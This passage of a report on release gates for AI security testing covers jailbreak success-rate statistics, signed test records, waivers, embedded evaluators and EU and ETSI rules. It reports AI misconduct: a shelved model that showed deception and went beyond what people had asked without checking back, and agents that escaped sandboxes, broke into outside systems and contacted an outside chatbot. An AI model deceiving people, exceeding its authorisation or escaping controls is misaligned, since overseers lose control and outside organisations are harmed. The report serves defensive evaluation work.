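| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 200 | 20% (8 of 40 scenarios) | 59% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the gap using jailbreak results for 159 prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula implies. But for most models the average over all prompts followed a much slower power law:

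−log(average success after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the type of attack. The power law arises because some prompts have very low success rates and still fail long after the easy ones have succeeded. For example, if success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1). After ten attempts that is 9%, compared with 0.1% if every prompt had a 50% success rate. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law because every prompt eventually worked on it.

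Testers can use this to forecast the effect of more attempts than they can run. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a curve to the success rates of individual prompts and calculate the average from it. On simulated data, their method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which extends the average directly. Their method requires testers to record how often each prompt succeeded, and its accuracy depends on how well the curve describes prompts that never succeeded. A prompt that fails all 200 attempts could still have a success rate of 1.5%.

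Unequal difficulty makes the formula overestimate the average, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula suggests. The safest approach is therefore to measure the result directly, using the number of attempts set in the threshold. That number also affects comparisons. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. In the same study, repeating requests unchanged appeared to succeed for 100% of them when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, compared with 50% under a language-model judge and 42% in an informal manual review.

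### Related test cases

Suites often contain many variations on a few templates. If one version of a fake invoice fails, a version with a different company name will probably fail too, so the second test adds little information. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ design effect

Here m is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 500 invoice injections are 25 variations on each of 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the suite is equivalent to about 147 independent cases. A run with no failures supports an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%. If all variations on a template always gave the same result, the suite would be equivalent to only 20 independent cases, and the upper bound would be 14%.

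The best remedy is to write more templates instead of more variations. For an existing suite, Kaur treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of this kind was the only method they tried that gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

Repeated attempts on one prompt also form a group. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model that gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers could calculate the share of prompts that ever failed, but not the share of responses that did, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur counts an adaptive attack as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each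 based on the last answer.

### Many thresholds at once

A release may have to meet separate limits for 20 kinds of attack. Requiring it to meet all of them doesn't raise the chance of passing a bad version, because a version that is bad in one category still has at most a 5% chance of passing that category. It does raise the chance of blocking a good version, and the remedy is to use larger samples rather than looser limits. With 300 trials per category and a 1% limit, a version with a true rate of 0.1% everywhere would pass all 20 only about once in 400 tries. With 1,000 trials per category, it would pass 93% of the time.

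The chance of passing a bad version grows when a team tests many candidates and releases one that passes. If 20 candidates are all bad and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming independent results. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. Each candidate must then pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes 597 clean trials for a 1% limit, instead of the 299 needed at 95%.

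When the candidates have a natural order, the correction can require fewer trials. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning safely, tests settings from the most cautious to the least and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5% error allowance, because a bad setting can be approved only if the first bad one passes. A team choosing the cutoff for an injection detector could do the same, starting with the cutoff that blocks the most.

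Comparisons across many measures also produce false alarms. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots adapt to a user's state of mind, found six safety failures in 72 cases with one set of instructions and one in 72 with another. A difference at least this large would occur by chance 11.6% of the time. Correcting for the study's other safety comparisons raised that figure to 57.9%.

*PresenceBench* rightly doesn't claim that the instructions caused harm. But a release gate shouldn't treat the result as evidence of safety, because the data are compatible with an increase in failures of up to 15.7 percentage points. Corrections of this kind make it harder to show a difference, so they favour whoever benefits from finding none. A gate should instead require the team to show that any increase is smaller than a limit it set beforehand.

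### Tuning against the same suite

Developers who fail a test usually change the system and run the test again. Even if the changes do nothing, the system will eventually pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so after 14 useless revisions the chance of at least one pass is about 50%, if the runs are independent.

Useful changes may teach the system to resist only the attacks in the suite, and running more trials on the same cases won't reveal this.

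In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, for example, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 25 of 129 environments with the existing safeguards. Anthropic then developed new safeguards, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129. The improvement is large, but Anthropic used the same environments to find the problem and test the fix, so the result is weaker evidence than zero successes in new environments would be. Even if the environments were new and independent, the upper bound on the share in which an attacker succeeds within ten attempts would be 2.3%. Anthropic does periodically replace these attacks once its models have learned to resist them.

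A team can deal with luck by limiting the number of official runs and dividing the 5% among them. If it allows ten runs, each gets 0.5%, and a 1% limit requires 528 clean trials per run. It can deal with tuning by developing against one set of attacks and keeping another for the release decision. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold such sets under controlled access. The attacks in the second set should come from different templates. Once developers have seen which of these attacks succeeded, the testers need new ones for the next release.

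## Enforcing the result in the release process

A release gate blocks any version that lacks the required test results, whereas a report only presents the findings. If a dashboard shows that 3% of attacks succeeded when the limit is 1%, the team can still release the version, and in a busy week nobody may look at the dashboard. A gate would block that version even if nobody read the results.

Most testing tools only report results. The scanner garak, for example, can mark a result as a failure, but this doesn't block a release unless someone configures the release process to stop on failures. System cards, in which developers publish a new model's test results, don't block releases either, since they usually appear after the developer has decided to release the model.

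### From a change to a deployed version

Suppose a developer edits the invoice assistant's system prompt so that it can handle a new invoice format. A gate could work as follows:

1. The developer submits the change, and a build server assembles the new version. It also writes a manifest, a file that lists every part of the system under test, with a hash of each part.
2. The server computes a hash of the manifest. This single fingerprint now identifies the whole system.
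3. A test service runs the suite on that version, using dummy suppliers and accounts.
4. A program compares the results with the thresholds and gives a verdict.
5. If the version passes, the test service signs a record containing the manifest's hash, the suite's version, the results and the date.
6. Before installing anything, the deployment service computes the hashes again from the files it has received. It refuses the version if the hashes don't match the record or if the signature is missing or invalid.

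The signature is a number computed from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If the developer changes one word of the system prompt after the test, the hash changes and the old record no longer applies. The developer can't sign a new record without the secret key, so the test service must keep that key where developers can't reach it.

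The signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the tests were any good.

The manifest needs to include anything that could change the result of an attack. For the invoice assistant, that means the model, the system prompt, the filters and their cutoffs, the tools with their permissions and descriptions, and settings such as temperature. Tool descriptions matter because some models are much easier to attack through them than through tool outputs. If another company runs a tool, it can change the description without telling anyone, so the assistant should use a saved copy and treat any difference from it as a change to the system.

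Some parts of the system are hard to record exactly. A company that rents a model can't compute a hash of the model's parameters, but it can request a dated version instead of the newest one, record the version's name, and run a small set of attacks every day to look for unannounced changes. Since answers vary between runs, it should compare the attacks' success rates rather than the exact text of the answers. Invoices and other retrieved documents change constantly, so the manifest can only record where they come from and how the system imports them.

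The rules for the verdict should treat a missing result as a failure. Otherwise, a version could pass because the test suite crashed before recording a successful attack. The rules should also check that the right suite ran with the required number of trials.

A release gate only works if changes can't bypass it. Many products let staff edit the system prompt or switch features on through an administration page without installing a new version, and these edits have to go through the gate too. Testers can check the gate by submitting three versions it should block: one with its safeguards switched off, one with no signature, and one that somebody changed by a single character after it passed.

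### Fast tests and slow tests

Developers may change a product many times a day, and few will wait hours for each result. Teams therefore run fast tests on every change and slow ones before a release.

The fast tests should include everything that ordinary software can check exactly, such as forged tool calls, schema checks, and prepared outputs sent through the sanitiser. These give the same result every time, so a single failure can block the change. The fast tests can also include a sample of replayed attacks on the whole system, but this sample needs a looser rule. Blocking a version when even one of 300 attacks succeeds stops too many good versions, and developers who see many false alarms will learn to rerun the test until it passes.

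Allowing up to three successes in 300 almost eliminates these false alarms and would still stop nearly every version with a true rate of 5%. It would also pass a version with a true rate of 1% about 65% of the time. The fast test is therefore good at catching a sudden collapse but can't show that a version meets a 1% limit, so passing it should allow a developer only to merge a change.

The slow tests include the larger samples needed for a confidence bound, adaptive attacks, long conversations, and human checks of the judge's verdicts. In a case study described below, each extra test added about six seconds. At that speed, the 299 clean trials needed for a 1% limit take half an hour, and the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit take five hours. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost.

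### What forces a retest

A pass applies only to the version tested, so every change needs some testing. The table shows where to start.

| Change | What may have become weaker | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any defence that relied on the old model's behaviour | The full suite |
| New system prompt | Refusals, and any caution that happened to stop attacks | Injection, jailbreak and leakage tests |
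| New tool or permission | Limits on what a successful injection can do | Forged tool calls, and injection through the tool's output and description |
| New filter or cutoff | Protection against attacks that the old filter stopped | Attacks on the filter, and harmless inputs that it should let through |
| New source of documents | Control over who can put text in front of the model | Injection through the real import process, and access rights |

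The full suite should run before every release, whatever the change was, because small changes can have effects elsewhere. For example, adding a domain to the list from which a page may load images looks like routine maintenance, but a permitted domain acted as the relay in EchoLeak.

A system may also need a retest when nothing in it has changed. A newly published attack can make an old pass out of date, so teams should retest the live version whenever they add an important attack to the suite. They should also retest it after replacing the judge, because otherwise they can't tell whether a different score on the next version comes from the system or the judge. Old versions should be retested too, because reinstalling the previous version is often the quickest way to repair a bad release, and that version's signed record may date from before the latest attacks.

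### A gate in practice

Few companies publish records of their release gates. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) is a detailed case study of a gate for a marketing assistant that a company was using internally before its first outside launch. The assistant consisted of eight specialised agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For four weeks, every change merged into the main codebase triggered an automatic test in a separate environment. The study covers 38 test runs across more than 20 internal releases. The main test suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios as the team added real conversations, attacks and earlier failures. A few runs used smaller suites.

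The gate had five thresholds. A version that met all of them got the verdict PROMOTE. If any score was below 70% of its threshold, the verdict was ROLLBACK, which meant immediate rejection. Anything in between was a HOLD, and engineers decided what to do.

| Measure | Needed for PROMOTE | ROLLBACK line | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
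| Context kept during multi-turn research | At least 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of requests stay within | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers citing evidence where needed | At least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs and rolled back the first two, in which only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any. In the next run, all such answers cited evidence. Maiorano also recalculated the verdicts with parts of the gate removed. Without the evidence threshold, both rolled-back runs would have passed, as they would have with conventional software tests alone.

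This is reasonable evidence that a gate can catch a serious fault that ordinary tests miss, but much weaker evidence about security. No version ever failed the safety threshold, so removing it changed no verdict. The safety score also changed only when the number of scenarios did. For example, it was 97% in all nine runs with 59 scenarios and 96% in all eight with 106. The study therefore provides no evidence that this part of the gate could distinguish a safer version from a less safe one.

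The safety threshold was also lenient. The ROLLBACK line was 66.5%, so a version that failed 30% of its safety tests would have gone to engineers for discussion instead of being rejected. A score of 97% on at most 133 scenarios was not enough to show that the true rate was above 95%.

Two of the promoted runs used only 13 scenarios. Maiorano describes the small suites as diagnostic, but the log records the same verdict for these runs as for one with 133 scenarios. A gate that controls real releases should give that verdict only to runs of the full suite.

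HOLD was never used, so the study can't show how well engineers would have handled borderline cases. Maiorano reports that no promoted version led to a later rollback, but the promotion and rollback decisions both came from the same gate. There were no outside users yet, so there was little independent evidence of what the gate had missed.

To check the gate's verdicts, Maiorano took 60 individual test cases, of which it had failed 20 and passed 40. Two people and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers without seeing the verdicts. The model agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60, or 63.3%. Since each accepted most of the answers, they would have agreed on about 57.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

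κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

(63.3% − 57.8%) ÷ (100% − 57.8%) ≈ 0.13

The two people did little better, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00 against the gate. They didn't agree closely with each other either (kappa 0.36).

Maiorano is partly right that the gate and the judge detect different faults. The gate had failed 16 of the 20 cases for being too slow and the other four for using the wrong agent or a similar fault, and neither problem is visible in the answer itself. But the judge also rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for reasons such as invented product features and text that broke off early. A gate meant to check whether answers are useful should have caught these. If the judge was right, more than a fifth of the sampled passes were mistakes.

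The published pseudocode mistakenly treats response time like the other scores, where higher is better. It would therefore reject any version that answered within 10.5 seconds and promote only those that took 15 seconds or more. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted several fast versions, but a team that copied the pseudocode would have a gate that ran without errors and made the wrong decisions.

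This is one author's study of one system, and the team wrote its own test questions. Maiorano set several of the thresholds slightly below what the system had achieved in earlier tests, so they are useful for detecting a decline but give little evidence of whether the system was good enough to begin with.

### Waivers

Sometimes a company has good reason to release a version that failed its security tests. Suppose attackers are exploiting the live invoice assistant, and 20% of their attacks succeed. A repaired version reduces this to 3%, which is still over the 1% limit. Blocking the repair would leave the company worse off. If the gate has no official exception for such cases, someone will bypass it without recording the decision.

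A waiver is that official exception, a recorded decision by a named person to release a version despite a failed test. It should state which test failed and by how much, why the release can't wait, what will reduce the harm in the meantime, and when the waiver expires. The test result stays in the record as a failure. The waiver should contain the version's hash and have its own signature, so that nobody can reuse it for a different version.

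The expiry date matters because harm accumulates. The company expected 50,000 hostile invoices a year and had a second control that stopped 99% of the fraudulent changes that got past the assistant. If 3% of attacks beat the assistant, the expected number of thefts is:

50,000 × 3% × 1% = 15 a year

This is three times the five thefts a year that the company can tolerate. Over one month it comes to 1.25 expected thefts, compared with a tolerable 0.42. A one-month waiver therefore adds less than one expected theft, while a waiver that nobody remembers to end adds ten a year.

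A compensating control can reduce the harm further. For that month, an employee could phone each supplier before the payment system accepts new bank details. If the calls stop nine out of ten of the remaining frauds, the expected number falls to about 0.13, well within the limit. The team should test this control before relying on it, since a written procedure doesn't reduce harm unless people follow it. Monitoring counts as a compensating control only if somebody has the time to do it and the power to stop the system.

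The waiver's expiry has to trigger an automatic response. For example, the deployment service could switch off the assistant's ability to change bank details, or reinstall an earlier version if that one is safer. Renewing the waiver should require approval from someone more senior and an explanation of why the repair is late.

The team that wants to ship the product should write the waiver request, because it knows the system best, but it shouldn't decide alone. It has a strong incentive to release, and other people usually bear the harm if the decision is wrong. It is better for the person responsible for the losses to decide, with a written opinion from a security team that doesn't report to the product's manager. For the invoice assistant, that person might be the head of payments. A company can accept the risk of losing its own money, but some failures, such as helping someone carry out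 a chemical attack, shouldn't be eligible for a waiver, because the company has no right to accept that risk on behalf of the victims.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for severe risks divides the decision among three bodies. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. This keeps the product team from deciding alone. But the leadership is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, so the arrangement depends heavily on how willing the board committee is to intervene.

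Companies should also count their waivers. If one in 50 releases needs a waiver, the limits are probably about right. If every other release needs one, either the limits are unrealistic or the company has stopped taking them seriously, and the gate is becoming a check that reports failures without blocking releases.

### What frontier developers have done

Leading AI developers do hold models back, but the recent public examples rest on judgement and not on published numerical limits.

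The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

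These were failures in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it, so they weren't strictly security tests. The case still shows that a failed test can stop a major product a few weeks before launch. But OpenAI described the standard only in words, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, had to meet the same standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on one kind of deception, but without a limit, it's hard to tell whether the results count as a pass.

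In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company controls models from training to public release. A summary in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages. Models start in an isolated research environment, then employees use them for real work, and finally the public gets access. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

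OpenAI tests models more broadly at each stage. Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI checks its alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier work with the company's coding assistant. Before public release, it runs more evaluations, and for its most advanced models it uses an automated attack system to check robustness again. Outside testers also examine the most capable models, and staff review monitoring alerts from internal use.

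OpenAI has good reason to put gates before the last stage. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, one of its research models bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. A gate just before public release would have come too late to prevent this. In September, an agent in training found a flaw in its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable model until 1 October.

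OpenAI says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. This limit is useful and outsiders could in principle check it, but it wouldn't shorten the time people take to decide to give the order. 日本時事新聞 reports no numerical pass mark for the safety reviews.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

If a decision rests on judgement, outsiders need a way to check that judgement. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A tester who sees only the finished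 model can't examine these procedures.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR can say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

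Anthropic compares this to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR's influence comes from what it publishes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

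The four do very different work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and feedback), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than independent assessment. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

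Transluce's project is the most relevant to release gates because it examines the quality of the tests themselves. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of the internal evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

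Transluce also has some protection because it accepts no payment for the pilot, it will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the board committee will receive its unredacted findings. However, if Transluce finds that an important test is unreliable, under the published terms it can complain to executives and the committee but cannot stop a release, so OpenAI would still decide how to respond.

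## What standards and laws require

Laws can oblige a company to test its models, and so can standards if a law or contract refers to them. Outside evaluators can criticise a company's tests but can't oblige it to run any. Several laws and standards now call for security testing before release, but none of the main ones in force sets a maximum attack success rate, so organisations still choose their own thresholds.

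### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI adopted its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Like other ETSI standards, it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an organisation can claim to conform without following the recommendations.

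| Testing provision | Who it applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test everything released to operators or users as part of a security assessment | Developers | Shall |
| Test the system before deploying it, with the developer's support | Operators | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Developers and operators | Shall |
| Check and sanitise data and inputs, and repeat this when revising the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Shall |
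| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Developers and operators | Should |
| Share test findings with operators | Developers | Should |
| Check whether outputs reveal non-public details of the model or its training data | Developers | Should |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Developers | Should |

Anyone who creates or adapts an AI system counts as a developer, and anyone who runs one in their own infrastructure counts as an operator. A bank that builds a chatbot on a rented model is both. It has to test the chatbot and re-run evaluations on the model.

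The standard is weaker on updates. Its separate recommendation on major updates suggests that a full retest is optional, although an updated model arguably counts as a newly released one, which developers must test. Developers and operators must, however, revisit their threat model whenever they introduce or change a setting. A company could therefore identify a new threat, as the standard requires, without having to rerun the whole test suite.

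The standard sets no pass mark. Operators choose their controls partly "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", and the standard allows for some remaining risk. For advice on checking conformity, it refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216. ETSI was still developing that document in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, which carries British government announcements. Without such guidance, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether 50 replayed attacks are enough for a security assessment.

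### Continuous auditing

Another ETSI document, TS 104 008, has more to say about thresholds. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes an audit that software repeats whenever an organisation deploys a new model, and at set intervals afterwards. Events such as a security anomaly can also trigger it. For the invoice assistant, it could work like this:

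1. The company lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to the assistant.
2. It chooses the qualities to check, such as cybersecurity, and identifies the risks to each, such as an invoice that changes a supplier's bank details.
3. It turns each risk into a measurable requirement, with a metric, a threshold and a testing frequency.
4. Software runs the tests and compares the results with the thresholds.
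5. The assistant receives a conformity status if it meets them. If a later result falls short, the status is revoked or adjusted.

This resembles a release gate that keeps running after release, except that losing the status doesn't by itself take the assistant out of service.

The company sets the thresholds, but it must justify each one by the system's intended use and the setting in which it will run. It must also identify sources of uncertainty, including any AI in the testing tools, which would cover a language-model judge. Calculating the size of the uncertainty is only recommended, so a company could conform without a confidence bound.

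An outside auditor may have to verify or accept the company's choices, but in a self-assessment the company audits itself and announces the result. Another clause removes a risk from the assessment if the company accepts it. Read literally, this clause would let a company accept the risk of prompt injection and keep its conformity status no matter how many injections succeed. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that every identified risk needs a requirement or a mitigation.

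ETSI presents continuous auditing as a way to meet the aims of the EU's AI Act, and acknowledges that the Act doesn't require it.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed testing rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

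The tests must also show that the system meets the EU AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it requires systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance, which describes most prompt injections.

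The Act doesn't specify how certain a provider must be that its system meets a probabilistic threshold. Suppose the limit is 1% and three of 300 attacks succeed. The provider could defend passing the system because the measured rate is 1%, or failing it because the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is about 2.6%.

Providers must keep dated and signed test reports, which authorities can request. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own compliance, so no outsider has to approve its thresholds before release.

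Many AI systems that need security tests aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. A chatbot that screens job applicants would be, but an invoice assistant probably wouldn't. The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes fraud detection. For systems that aren't high-risk, the pressure to test has to come from other laws, customers or the company itself.

### The largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It sets no numerical threshold for how well the safeguards on these models must perform.

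Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Because the required testing focuses on systemic risk, it is narrower than a general security test. It clearly covers a jailbreak that gives people help with biological weapons, but may not cover a prompt injection that leaks one user's email.

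The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk they identify, normally by defining measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. They must allow a safety margin and may release the model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This works like a release gate, but the company defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable. The code also requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure.

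The code calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Dates and the missing standard

In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, says the law postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12.

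| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on certain sexual images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

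The European Union's new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans effectively require some security testing already. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system not intended to generate such material is still banned if that output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

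Adequate safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A developer would find this hard to demonstrate without jailbreak tests. The preamble doesn't specify how large a reduction is sufficient. Testing also carries legal risk because producing child abuse material can itself be a crime, but the preamble accepts red teaming to test safeguards where national law provides a defence.

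The EU attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards. A harmonised standard turns a law's general requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The planned standard for cybersecurity is *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), also called prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. They also sent out a draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), that month.

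*Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft published by Germany's standards body, DIN, has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential information. It also covers when to test and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. According to DIN's notice, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the contents list shows that the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain a limit for every kind of attack.

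The German consultation ended on 15 July, according to DIN. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on standards for the Act if the consultation goes well, and to leave comments for the next version. Providers would get a standard sooner, but any objection to the acceptance criteria would have to wait for that version.

### Britain, the United States and Singapore

Britain's AI cyber security code of practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary and was the basis for ETSI's standard. The two documents have much the same testing provisions, including the recommendation to use independent testers. Wired-Gov reported that the government would update the code to match the ETSI standard.

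In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 calls for organisations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming against prompt injection, adversarial examples, poisoning, membership inference and model extraction, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

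Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines in 2024 that advise organisations to release AI systems only after appropriate and effective security checks. These guidelines are also voluntary. The 95% default in Singapore's Litmus service is the closest any of these governments comes to an official number, but it isn't a legal limit.

### The agents that escaped

In the summer of 2026, two incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers tests before release. In one, OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face. In the other, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

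The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about security and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

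On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes this exemption, which covers product-oriented research, from the one for scientific research. Both incidents happened during internal tests, so the lawyers' reading follows the wording closely.

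The EU AI Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing in "real-world conditions". *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that this term means temporary tests outside the laboratory to gather data and verify conformity. The agents did attack real organisations, but nobody had planned the escapes as tests of that kind, so this exclusion doesn't seem to apply.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is the better argument, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The duty to address risks from development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. However, Article 55 applies to providers, who by definition put a model on the market, so the argument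 is weaker for a research model that a company never releases.

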